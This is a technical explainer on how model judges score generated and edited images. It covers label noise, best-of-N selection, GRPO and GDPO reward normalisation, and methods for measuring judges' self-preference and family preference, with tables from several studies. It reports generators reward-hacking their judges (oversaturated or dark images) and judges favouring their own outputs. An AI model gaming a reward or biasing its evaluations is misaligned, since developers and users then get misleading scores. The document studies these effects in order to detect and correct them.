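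A judge's passing labels are also less reliable as training data for the kinds of edit that the generator often gets wrong, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. In Pico-Banana-400K, the success rate ranged from 93% for strong artistic styles to 58% for changing a font. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 10% of bad edits and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. About 1% of the edits that pass are bad if 90% of all the edits are good, but almost 10% are bad if only half are good.

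### Scores near the cut

Re-query noise causes most of its wrong labels close to the threshold. The table assumes a cut of 0.7 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05:

| Average score over many calls | Passes with one call | Passes with the mean of four calls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2% | under 1% |
| 0.65 | 16% | 2% |
| 0.68 | 34% | 21% |
| 0.72 | 66% | 79% |

Repeat calls are worthwhile mainly for scores between 0.6 and 0.8, so a developer could score every edit once and repeat the call only in that range. Even then, edits at 0.68 and 0.72 will often get the wrong label, though these mistakes matter less than passing an edit at 0.4.

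In a preference pair, an edit that scores 0.71 and one that scores 0.69 get opposite labels, although the judge can hardly tell them apart. Requiring a minimum gap between the two scores removes such pairs. In *RubricRM*, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with human scores when they collected extra data to train a judge of generated images. Three experts rated each image on a ten-point scale, and the researchers kept a pair only if the scores differed by more than five points and all three experts preferred the same image. This filtering makes the labels cleaner, but a model trained only on the remaining pairs would have no close comparisons to learn from.

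### Picking the highest score

Instead of applying a threshold, a developer can generate several images per prompt and keep the one with the highest score. This best-of-N selection favors images that the judge overrates. With 16 equally good images and noise of 0.5 points in the scores, the highest score is about 0.9 points too high on average. If quality also varies by 0.5 points, the chosen image is about 0.6 points better than average, but its score is about 1.2 points above average, twice the real gain.

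Averaging a judge's scores over repeated calls reduces only the part of this error that comes from noise. A different judge might catch flaws that the first one consistently misses, but it could also miss the same ones.

Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, tested this with human labels. For each of 398 prompts, the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium made 16 images, and a vision-language model, InternVL3.5-8B, picked one. Bhatnagar compared the picks with single images from a version of the same generator that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning (RL). People and other models then decided whether each image matched its prompt. The table gives the results of two rounds of checks, with new random draws of images in the second:

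| Judge | Wrong picks passed | Wrong RL images passed | Accuracy of picks minus RL, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | −5.5 and −6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.7% and 40.9% | 18.8% and 6.7% | +0.5 and +3.5 |
| Idefics3-8B | 32.2% and 35.7% | 17.7% and 10.1% | −3.8 and −0.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.1% and 35.7% | 14.6% and 7.9% | −1.5 and −0.8 |

Human raters judged the RL images correct more often. All three model judges showed a smaller gap or none, because they passed so many of the incorrect images that the picker had chosen. Bhatnagar's explanation is that the picker preferred each image it chose to 15 others, so the incorrect ones tend to be wrong in ways that vision-language models overlook. The picker and the two Qwen judges have related language models, but the third judge, Idefics3, is built on Llama. A larger judge did little better.

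The wrong RL images differ from the wrong picks in more than selection, so wrong images chosen at random from the original generator would isolate the effect better. Each percentage is also based on only about 90 to 120 wrong images. The result is still a warning for anyone who plans to clean selected data with a second model judge. In the first check, 29.6% of the picks were wrong, and keeping only those that Qwen3-VL-8B also passed would have cut this to about 13%. This improvement is much smaller than the judge's 95% pass rate on correct images might lead a developer to expect.

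### Rewards within a group

Scores used as rewards need no threshold. Much recent work on image generators uses a reinforcement learning method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The generator makes several images for one prompt, often eight, and the judge scores each. An image's **advantage** is its z-score within this group. Training makes images with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, and a larger advantage has a stronger effect. GRPO uses the group's mean as the expected score for a prompt, whereas older methods need a second network to estimate it.

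Scores of 5, 6, 7 and 8 give advantages of −1.16, −0.39, 0.39 and 1.16. (Standard deviations from here on divide by one less than the number of scores.) Severity and uniform range compression don't change the advantages, because they cancel out in any z-score.

The scores still contain noise and the judge's steady preferences, so if the judge gives higher scores to images with warm light, the generator learns to produce warm light. A single wrong score also affects the advantages of the whole group. If the judge mistakenly gives the last image a 1 instead of an 8, the difference in advantage between the images scored 5 and 7 falls from 1.55 to 0.76. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves that as one faulty reward grows, the differences between the other advantages shrink towards zero.

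### Normalising each axis first

With several axes, the usual method adds the scores and then calculates advantages from the totals. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, argue that this loses information. Their method, developed at NVIDIA, calculates z-scores for each reward separately, adds them up, and then rescales the sums across the whole training batch. Their example has two outputs and two yes/no rewards. The first output meets neither requirement:

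| Second output meets | Totals | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages under GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One requirement | 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| Both requirements | 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

Under GRPO, meeting both requirements earns no more than meeting one. Under GDPO, each requirement that separates the two outputs contributes 0.71, so meeting both earns twice as much. (The table leaves out the final rescaling.)

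In this case the loss comes from dividing by the standard deviation, not from the addition, because subtracting the mean alone gives ±0.5 and ±1. With more outputs, GDPO also distinguishes between some outputs with equal totals. Suppose only the first of four outputs meets requirement A, the second and third meet B, and the fourth meets neither. GRPO gives the first three the same advantage, 0.5. GDPO gives 0.63 to the first and 0.37 to the second and third, because fewer outputs met A.

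This distinction isn't always desirable. If A and B are equally valuable, the first three outputs are equally good, and GRPO treats them correctly. GDPO in effect reweights the axes, as z-scores do on a leaderboard, but separately for each prompt. It also can't separate outputs when there are two equally weighted rewards and every output in the group has the same total. Liu and colleagues cite rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, 0, 1 as a case where GDPO gives non-zero advantages, but the two sets of z-scores cancel exactly.

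#### Results on text and captions

The GDPO experiments trained language models to call software tools, solve mathematics problems and write code:

| Task and measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls: accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Tool calls: correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME mathematics problems: accuracy | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| AIME: answers over the length limit | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| CodeContests programming problems: tests passed | 65.6% | 65.6% |
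| CodeContests: answers over the length limit | 19.3% | 15.8% |

The tool-calling figures are averages over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the others come from a 7-billion-parameter model. GDPO was better on most measures. On AIME, neither method matched the model's 55.4% accuracy before training, because training also pushed it towards shorter answers.

Halving the length reward's weight had little effect. Liu and colleagues had more success giving the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME to 57.7%, although 12.3% of answers then exceeded the length limit. The multiplication in WeLM-Image's editing reward serves the same purpose, since it stops success on an easy axis from making up for failure on the main one.

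Simple programs calculated all these rewards by checking format, length or correctness, so the results don't show how GDPO performs with noisy scores from a model judge. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this in *BalCapRL*, which applies GDPO to image captions. Their judges assess what share of a caption's statements are true, how much of a reference caption it covers and how well it is written. Under GRPO, a caption with 0.9 for truth and 0.3 for coverage gets the same advantage as one with those two scores swapped, if the writing is equally good. They report that normalising each reward separately worked better than GRPO. Their full method raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 43.3 to 50.8 on DCScore, which measures correctness and completeness, but that method also included a new rule for caption length.

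WeLM-Image uses GDPO to combine four rewards for generated images, each from a separate vision-language model. The weights depend on the kind of prompt, so text rendering counts for more in a poster than in a portrait. The alignment judge receives all the images for a prompt together, which should make its scoring more consistent within the group but could also introduce the order effects described earlier. Before training, Tencent's researchers removed prompts whose images had combined rewards that were too high, too low or too similar.

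### When the images hardly differ

The main objection to normalising within groups is that it erases the size of the differences, as noted earlier for groups of two. Take one group with scores of 8, 8, 8 and 8.1, and another with 5, 5, 5 and 9. In both, the first three images get −0.5 and the fourth gets 1.5. A 0.1-point difference, which could easily be noise, therefore changes the generator as much as a four-point difference. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), on recommendation systems, proves the same for larger groups. If one of eight equal rewards rises, the advantages are 2.47 for that output and −0.35 for the others, however small the rise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that the minimum error in a prompt's training signal grows as the variance of its rewards shrinks, so halving their standard deviation quadruples it.

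Calculating z-scores for each axis can make the problem worse. Here are four invented images that differ greatly in prompt alignment and hardly at all in artifacts:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Absence of artifacts | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.1 |
| Advantage, axes added first | 1.17 | 0.38 | −0.40 | −1.15 |
| Advantage, axes normalised first | 0.66 | −0.11 | −0.89 | 0.34 |

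With the axes normalised first, image 4 gets a positive advantage and ranks above image 2 only because of a tenth of a point. WeLM-Image's filter might not remove this prompt, because it uses the spread of the combined reward, which is large. A developer who uses GDPO with model judges therefore needs to check the spread on every axis.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this effect "illusory advantage" and blame it for reward hacking in image generators. They trained the generator FLUX.1-dev with GRPO and several reward models that score one image at a time. These models often gave similar images nearly identical scores. As training continued, the scores rose but the images deteriorated. Training with HPSv2 led to oversaturated colours, and training with UnifiedReward led to unnaturally dark images.

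#### Pairwise rewards

To fix this, Wang and colleagues have a model compare every pair of images in the group. Each image's reward is its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins, and GRPO normalises the win rates as usual. On UniGenBench, their own benchmark of prompt alignment, the original generator scored 61.3. Training with HPSv2 lowered the score to 58.8, training with UnifiedReward raised it to 63.6, and training with win rates raised it to 69.5. The win-rate version also did best on three image-quality metrics not used in training, and Wang and colleagues report that its images avoided both the dark style and the oversaturation.

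Some of the gain may come from a better judge rather than the pairwise form of the reward, however, because the pairwise judge was UnifiedReward-Think, a newer model that reasons before it answers. The method also takes a lot of compute, because a group of eight images makes 28 pairs.

Win rates don't show how large the differences are either. Without ties, one image has to win every comparison, so four almost identical images get win rates as widely spread as those of four very different ones. Comparing pairs helps if the judge is better at choosing between similar images than at scoring them. If the images are equally good, noise or order effects produce as strong a signal as real differences in quality would.

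#### Keeping or dropping small differences

Other remedies change what happens to groups with little spread. The simplest is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. A related method divides by one standard deviation for the whole batch, as *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* does. Kan and colleagues instead set all advantages to zero if a group's standard deviation is below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. (They were training the judge itself, which earned rewards for matching reference scores, but the calculation is the same for an image generator.) Applied to the two groups above, with scores out of 10, the methods give the fourth image these advantages:

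| Method | 8, 8, 8, 8.1 | 5, 5, 5, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Win rates without ties, if the fourth image wins every comparison | 1.2 to 1.5 | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| Mean subtracted, no division | 0.075 | 3 |
| One standard deviation for both groups | 0.06 | 2.3 |
| Groups with little spread dropped | 0 | 1.5 |

The evidence on removing the division is mixed. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) found that training improved faster and reached higher rewards without it. In tool-calling experiments by Liu and colleagues, a model trained without the division learned to call tools about as well as under GRPO but never learned the required format (0% correct), possibly because the correctness reward had a range of six points and the format reward only one. Without the division, differences in a reward with a narrow range stay small even when that reward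 is important. Rescaling the rewards beforehand might have prevented this.

Dropping groups works only if the cut-off is well above the judge's noise. Suppose the cut-off is a standard deviation of 0.05 on the 0 to 1 scale, and a group contains eight equally good images. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.04, about one such group in seven exceeds the cut-off by chance and stays in training. If the noise is 0.1, or one point out of 10, 97% of them stay, and the filter is almost useless. Measuring the noise floor, as described earlier, shows where the cut-off should be.

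Small score differences can reflect real differences in quality. In the video study by Tang and colleagues, Qwen's expected scores were close together but still put most pairs in the right order. A judge that uses a narrow range of scores can correctly rate the better of two images only 0.1 higher. Dividing by the standard deviation recovers this signal, while a filter with a fixed cut-off would discard it. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) also finds that the division inflates advantages. It recommends both removing prompts with little variance and using reward models that discriminate better. A better judge would reduce the need to choose between amplifying noise and losing information.

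#### Steady preferences

None of these remedies removes a judge's consistent biases. Wang and colleagues point out that shrinking the advantages only slows the generator's drift towards outputs the reward model overrates. If the judge gives dark images two extra points, the gap is well above the noise, and every filter in the table lets it through. A pairwise judge with the same bias would reward dark images too.

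A judge that resembles the reward can also make the results of training look better than they are. The RL model in Bhatnagar's study was trained with a reward that uses a detector to find objects and then checks their colours. A judge of the same kind passed 89.7% of the RL model's correct images but only 78.9% of the correct picks from the original generator. In the first check, the RL model led by 10.8 points under this judge, about twice its lead when people judged the images. Replacing the judge's colour classifier with one trained elsewhere reduced this bias but didn't remove it. Bhatnagar recommends evaluating with a judge of a different kind from both the reward and the picker, or having people check the selected images.

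## How to tell self-preference from real quality

Bhatnagar's results show that a judge resembling the training reward can make a generator look better than it is. A judge may also be related to the generator, as when Google's Gemini scores images from Google's Nano Banana. If those images get the top score, the judge may favour models from its own family, or the images may be the best.

Self-preference is a judge's undeserved favour for its own outputs, and family preference is the same favour for related models' outputs. Neither includes general leniency. A judge that adds a point to every score overrates its own outputs but has no self-preference, because it overrates all other outputs by the same amount.

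Neither term implies a particular cause. Suppose a judge gives higher scores to images with warm light, and the images it generates tend to have warm light. Its images will score too high and distort a leaderboard equally whether or not the judge identifies them as its own.

In the additive model, self-preference is one part of the interaction between judge and output. Without the other interactions, stretch and noise, the score is

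$$x_{ij} = q_i + s_j + f_j \, [i = j]$$

where $f_j$ is the favour that judge $j$ adds to its own output. The bracket is 1 if judge $j$ made output $i$ and 0 otherwise. For family preference, it is 1 whenever the judge and the generator are related.

### Three judges that score each other

Suppose models A, B and C each generate an image for the same prompt, and each then scores all three images. Model A has no severity offset, model B adds one point to every score, and model C subtracts one. Model A also adds 0.5 to its own image's score.

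| | Real quality | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image from A | 7 | 7.5 | 8 | 6 |
| Image from B | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Image from C | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Own image minus average of the other two | | +2.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 |

Judge A's self-preference is only 0.5, and judges B and C have none. An evaluator sees the scores but not the real quality, so the last row seems to show strong self-preference in A, none in B and negative self-preference in C. Most of the pattern in that row arises because A generates the best image and C the worst.

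To remove the effect of quality, the evaluator can calculate the same gap from the other judges' scores and subtract it from judge A's. Judge B scores A's image 1.5 points above the average of the other two images (8 against 6.5), and so does judge C (6 against 4.5). Subtracting 1.5 from judge A's gap of 2.0 recovers the favour of 0.5. Severity cancels because each gap is a difference between scores from the same judge.

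The result is exact only because judges B and C are fair. If they also added 0.5 to their own images, each would put A's image 1.25 points ahead, and the estimate for judge A would rise to 0.75. The evaluator can avoid this by leaving out each reference judge's own image, so that judge A is compared with judge B only on the images from A and C, where their gaps are 2.5 and 2.0. A related judge causes the opposite error. If B belonged to A's family and added 0.3 to A's image, the average gap of the other judges would be 1.65 and the estimate would fall to 0.35.

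Judge A's higher score for its own image may also reflect real quality. If the image contains correct Chinese lettering that judges B and C can't read, it may deserve the extra half point. Only outside evidence of quality could show whether it does.

### How z-scores hide the favour

Here are the same scores after standardising each judge's column. (The standard deviations divide by the number of scores, as in the five-image example.)

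| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image from A | 1.30 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Image from B | −0.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Image from C | −1.14 | −1.22 | −1.22 |

A fair judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.82, so the favour of 0.5 equals 0.61 standard deviations. But judge A's z-score for its own image is only 0.07 higher than the other judges'. Part of the favour disappears because it raises judge A's mean by a third of 0.5. It also raises judge A's standard deviation from 0.82 to 1.03, which shrinks the lead that A's image would have had from a fair judge. Comparing the gaps between A's image and the other images doesn't solve the problem, because the gap is 1.95 for judge A and 1.84 for the other judges, a difference of only 0.11.

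Z-scoring hides less of the favour in larger datasets. If each generator made many images whose quality varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the favour would be worth 0.23 standard deviations, of which 0.13 would remain visible. But z-scores don't remove self-preference in either case. In the small table, judge A's favour also pushes B's image down and C's image up.

With raw scores, a stretched scale can look like favour. A judge that favours no image but spreads its scores a third more widely would give the three images 7.33, 6 and 4.67. Its gap for A's image would be 2.0, the same as judge A's.

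Calculating the mean and standard deviation from the other generators' images alone avoids both problems. With the images from B and C as the reference set, A's image gets a z-score of 4.0 from judge A, 3.0 from judge B and 3.0 from the judge with the stretched scale. The difference of 1.0 is judge A's full favour of 0.5 divided by the standard deviation of 0.5. With real data, the reference set should contain many outputs, preferably from generators unrelated to any judge.

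### Four ways to estimate it

Researchers have used several measures of quality to separate a deserved score from favour:

| Method | Measure of quality | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with other judges | Other judges' scores for the same outputs | The other judges have no favour for or against these outputs |
| Gold judgments | Verdicts from people or an outside panel | The verdicts are right on average, and the judge isn't just guessing |
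| Regression | Generator effects estimated from all the scores | Severity, quality and favour add up, and the favour is similar across judges |
| Equal-quality pairs | Nearly equal benchmark scores | The outputs really are equal, including in ways the benchmark misses |

The studies below all concern judges of text. (Philautia-Eval, which tests judges that see images, comes up in the next section.)

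#### Comparison with other judges

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) show in *Who Judges Matters* how misleading the obvious measure of self-preference can be. They took two models of different sizes from each of four families and had every family judge pairs of responses from all four. No model judged its own responses, so the study measures preference for a model's own family. For each judge, they calculated the average share of a win it gave to each family's responses. A judge's severity can't affect these shares, because it has exactly one win to give per pair.

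They write the share that judge family $j$ gives to candidate family $c$ as

$$P(j, c) = \mu + a_j + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

where $b_c$ is the candidate's general strength and $\gamma_{jc}$ the interaction. ($a_j$, the judge effect, drops out because every judge gives out the same total.) Comparing a judge's support for its own family $f$ with its support for the other three gives $\frac{4}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$, which mixes strength with favour. Comparing the related judge with the other three judges on the same family's responses gives $\frac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$, and strength cancels out. The factor 4/3 appears because the effects sum to zero across the four families.

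| Family | Strength | Own family minus other families, in points | Related judge minus other judges, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | +0.19 | +16.0 | +7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | +0.05 | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| Gemma 2 | −0.06 | +5.7 | +8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.18 | −0.4 | +7.6 |

The first measure correlated at 0.95 with the strength of the model families. It made Qwen look very biased and Yi look fair, although their corrected figures are the same.

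#### Gold judgments

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare the judge's verdicts with gold judgments, which are the majority verdicts of three models from other families (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3). Their DBG score is the win rate the judge gives its own responses minus the win rate those responses get under the gold judgments.

The choice of reference can reverse whether a model seems to favour itself. When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared its own responses with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, it chose its own 52.3% of the time. Llama chose Qwen's responses 50.0% of the time, so Qwen seems to favour itself if Llama is the reference. But the gold judges chose Qwen's responses 54.5% of the time, which suggests that Qwen slightly underrated itself and Llama favoured its own responses. These differences are small for a test with 500 prompts. In a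 check on 100 other pairs, the gold win rate was 66%, three points above the human win rate, and the gold and human judgments agreed on 74% of the pairs. DBG scores of two or three points are therefore hard to interpret.

The DBG score also depends on how far apart the responses are in quality. In their model, the judge chooses its own response with probability $\sigma(\delta + b)$, where $\delta$ is the quality gap, $b$ the favour and $\sigma$ the S-shaped logistic function that turns any number into a probability. The DBG score is the average of

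$$\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)$$

When the two responses are equally good, a self-preference of $b = 0.5$ raises the rate at which the judge picks its own response from 50% to 62%. When its own response is much better ($\delta = 3$), the same self-preference raises that rate only from 95% to 97%.

Weak judges cause a bigger problem because they can get a high DBG score by guessing. A judge that guesses will pick its own response half the time, so if the gold judges pick that response 8% of the time, the DBG score is 42 points (50 minus 8) even though the judge has no self-preference. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct scored 41.7 points when paired with the 70-billion-parameter Llama, while the 14-billion-parameter Qwen scored 2.1. The researchers conclude that larger models have less self-preference, but guessing could also explain the smaller model's high score.

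Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this possibility. They took cases in which the judge's own response was the worse of the two, then replaced it with another model's response that was also worse than the same rival. If the judge is merely guessing, it should pick the replacement just as often. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-Instruct judges on the AlpacaEval prompts, which Chen and colleagues also used:

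| Size of judge | Chose its own worse response | Excess over other models' worse responses, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7B | 37.6% | +4.9 |
| 14B | 24.9% | +9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3% | +11.9 |

The smallest judge was guessing, and under this test the measured self-preference grows with judge size, reversing the earlier conclusion. The larger judges are still better to use because they chose their own worse response much less often, but more of their remaining errors depended on which model wrote the response. In reproductions of four earlier studies, about half of the reported cases of self-preference were no longer statistically significant under this test. It relies on the gold judgments to identify the worse response and assumes that two losing responses are about equally bad.

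#### Regression

A regression estimates judge effects, generator effects and favour together. Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *CAREBench*, used one to check a benchmark of chatbot responses to prompts that involve risks to children. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 judged whether responses were acceptable, including responses from their own families. The regression was

$$\log \frac{P(\text{unacceptable})}{P(\text{acceptable})} = \alpha + \beta \, [\text{same family}] + \text{judge effect} + \text{generator effect}$$

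The estimated effect of family preference, $\beta$, is −0.350 across 7,489 judgments, which multiplies the odds of an unacceptable verdict by 0.70. If a judge would otherwise reject 30% of a model's responses, family preference lowers this to about 23%. The effect hardly changed the ranking, because the differences between models were much larger. With Claude removed from the panel, Claude Opus 4.6 was still among the models with few failures and GPT-5.4 was still among those with many.

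A single $\beta$ is an average over the judges. In the three-judge example, a regression with one favour term gives 0.17, although one judge has a favour of 0.5 and the other two have none. The study's p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁹ also deserves caution, because the judgments come from only a few combinations of judge and generator, and each combination can have quirks that repeat over hundreds of responses.

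In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models wrote descriptions of products, scientific papers and films, and the same five models then chose between a model's description and a person's. To measure self-preference, he estimated how much more often a model chose its own description than would be expected from the description's general appeal and the model's general tendency to choose model-written text.

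The own-model premium was highly significant, at 3.9 standard errors, when all 21,828 choices were treated as independent. But the combinations of writer and chooser varied about four times as much as random sampling would explain, so the study used a permutation test, which changes which chooser counts as the "own" model for each writer. Of the 120 possible assignments, 17 produced a premium at least as large as the real one, so the result could easily be chance.

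#### Equal-quality pairs

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used only pairs of responses that seemed equally good. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each response from 0 to 10, and two responses counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. The judge then compared its own response with an equal one in both orders. They measured self-preference as the share of pairs in which the judge chose its own response both times, minus a baseline from pairs of other models' responses.

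| Judge | Chose its own response both times | Baseline | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | about 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Of the 20 judges, eight favoured their own responses, nine favoured other models' responses and three were near zero. A result near zero doesn't always mean that a judge is fair. Llama-3.2-3B almost never chose the same response in both orders, so it could show little preference for any model's responses.

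The baseline corrects for this kind of inconsistency, but not for a style that judges in general like or dislike. It averages over other models' responses, with each taking a turn as the target, so it equals half the share of pairs that the judge decides consistently. If every judge liked LongCat's style, LongCat would choose its own responses more often than the baseline even if it didn't favour them for being its own. Claude's negative result could also mean that judges in general like its responses less than the benchmark scores suggest. Having other judges compare the same pairs would distinguish a judge's bias about its own responses from a preference that judges share.

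The pairs may also be less equal than they look. The two benchmark judges differed by 0.54 points on average when scoring the same response, more than twice the tolerance of 0.25. When a strong and a weak model get the same score, that score is probably too low for the strong model's response and too high for the weak one's, so the strong model's response is more likely to be better. Three human experts agreed with the classification into equal and unequal pairs in 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases.

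### How large the effect is for text

The other studies that compare judges on the same text point to smaller effects than the extremes Yang and colleagues found. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 judges with human preferences in seven languages. In nine of the 12 pairings of a judge with responses from its own model or family, the judge favoured those responses by 5.2 to 11.0 points more than expected from the preferences of human annotators and unrelated judges.

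The exceptions don't follow model families. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own responses by 10.0 points but scored 7.0 points below expectation on GPT-4's. GPT-5 had the largest effect, 11.0 points, also on GPT-4's responses. Llama-3.3-70B slightly disfavoured its own responses. Only one annotator labelled each comparison, so some of these figures may reflect individual taste.

The family preference that Awuni and colleagues found also remained after accounting for human judgments. On 248 pairs where two annotators agreed, adding their verdict to a regression changed the family coefficient only from 0.370 to 0.382. If the judges had just been better at spotting quality in related models' responses, the coefficient should have fallen.

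The average lift of 6.7 points may be too low, because the judges reversed 55.4% of their choices when the responses swapped places, and counting each reversed pair as a tie hides any favour. Among the pairs that the judges decided consistently, the lift was 21.1 points, though those pairs aren't a representative sample. Even 6.7 points is large compared with the differences on many leaderboards. Among the top ten models on one version of AlpacaEval, the median gap between adjacent models was 1.09 points.

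In contrast, Żatuchin detected no own-model premium. His estimate over all three kinds of description was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The test had a 97% chance of detecting a five-point premium, but it could easily have missed one of two or three points. He tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three other models released no later than 2024. He declares that he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, though anyone can repeat his calculations from the public data.

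These results don't necessarily conflict. In the reanalysed experiment, each model chose between a model's text and a person's, whereas most of the other judges compared two models' texts. Models may favour any model's product description over a human one so strongly that having written it themselves makes little difference. The five models chose GPT-4's descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

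If every judge overrates model-written text by the same amount, comparing one judge's scores with the others' would not reveal it, because the overrating cancels out along with quality. An evaluator needs human judgments to check whether a judge treats human and model-written outputs equally.

Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, had Gemma, Llama and Qwen judges rank writing feedback from smaller models of the same families, and report that the judges favored their own families only slightly. The size of the effect seems to depend on the models and the task, so an evaluator can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount.

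### Why judges might favour their own outputs

The best-supported explanation for self-preference is that judges prefer text to which they assign high probability. A judge's own writing tends to get high probabilities because the judge produced it by choosing likely tokens. According to Żatuchin, Wataoka and colleagues showed in 2024 that judges give higher scores to likely text whoever wrote it. Self-preference would then be a special case of a general preference for likely text.

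Awuni and colleagues tested whether this could explain family preference. Their judges assigned responses from their own family an average log-probability of −0.69 per token (a typical token probability of about 50%), compared with −1.38 (about 25%) for responses from other families. Adding this difference in likelihood to the regression reduced the family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

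The regression doesn't prove that likelihood causes 61% of the effect. Clear writing may be both easier to predict and better, and adding a variable to this kind of regression can change the coefficients for purely mathematical reasons. The likelihood calculation also used only the first 400 characters of each response. A stronger test would change how likely a text is while keeping its quality the same.

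Shared style could also explain why a judge prefers its own responses. To test this, Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both responses in the same style, and they removed DeepSeek-V3 from the gold panel for this test. The DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points with an "attractive" style, and the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 8.4 to 5.9 with a humorous one. But rewriting may also have made the responses more equal in quality. That alone would lower the DBG score of a judge that often guesses, because the gold win rate would move closer to 50%.

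In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were trained on the same conversations. Their DBG scores were 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 for the versions their developers had trained on different data. Similar training may give two models similar standards as well as a similar style.

Other evidence on style is mixed. Mikhailov and colleagues found the largest effects for overall quality (5.7 points) and naturalness (5.3), where style should matter most, and the smallest for safety (1.7). But the annotators called 94.6% of the safety comparisons ties, so there was rarely a real difference to judge. Awuni and colleagues found that a measure of similarity in style and meaning didn't predict which response a judge would choose, though the measure may miss details such as lists and headings.

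A judge may also make the same mistake when it answers a question and when it grades the answer. For example, it may get a mathematics problem wrong and later mark its own answer correct. The test by Roytburg and colleagues would count this as self-preference, since the judge may be able to detect the mistake in another model's wrong answer. Żatuchin raises a similar concern about an experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which models preferred background passages they had written. Those passages repeated claims the models would already have judged true.

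The evidence that judges recognise their own work is less consistent. In Żatuchin's summary of earlier research, one study of three models linked self-preference to self-recognition, while two others found no consistent self-recognition across ten models. He also cites a study by Chae and colleagues in which labelling a response as the judge's own was alone enough to change its score. Evaluators can rule out this labelling effect by keeping generator names out of prompts and file names, but a judge might still favour related outputs because of their likelihood, style or shared mistakes.

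## What is known about self-preference in judges that see images

Much less evidence exists for judges that see images. Lee and colleagues, who released the MM-JudgeBias benchmark in April 2026, write that direct measurements of bias in multimodal judges are limited and that earlier work on self-preference covered only text. In the largest test with images, published the same month, Koyama, Wada and colleagues had 12 vision-language models write captions for photographs and then score each other's captions (*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, 2026).

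### Twelve models score each other's captions

Twelve models each wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 photographs, producing 54,000 captions. Every model then scored all the captions from 0 to 100, once with ten human-written captions of the same photograph for reference and once without, producing 1,296,000 scores. The scoring prompt didn't identify which model had written a caption.

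Philautia-Eval puts the average scores in a grid with a row for each generator and a column for each judge. It first standardises each column, which removes differences in how harshly the judges score and how widely they spread their scores. The judges differed a lot: with scores rescaled to a range of 0 to 1, DeepSeek-VL2 averaged 0.82 and Molmo 0.49. It then standardises each row, which removes the generator's general quality as the 12 judges see it. A model's self-score is the value where its own row and column meet. It is positive if the model placed its own captions higher than the judges did on average.

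All 12 self-scores were positive, with and without the reference captions. Here are six of them:

| Model | With references | Without references |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.02 | 3.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.64 | 1.84 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 2.62 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 1.12 |

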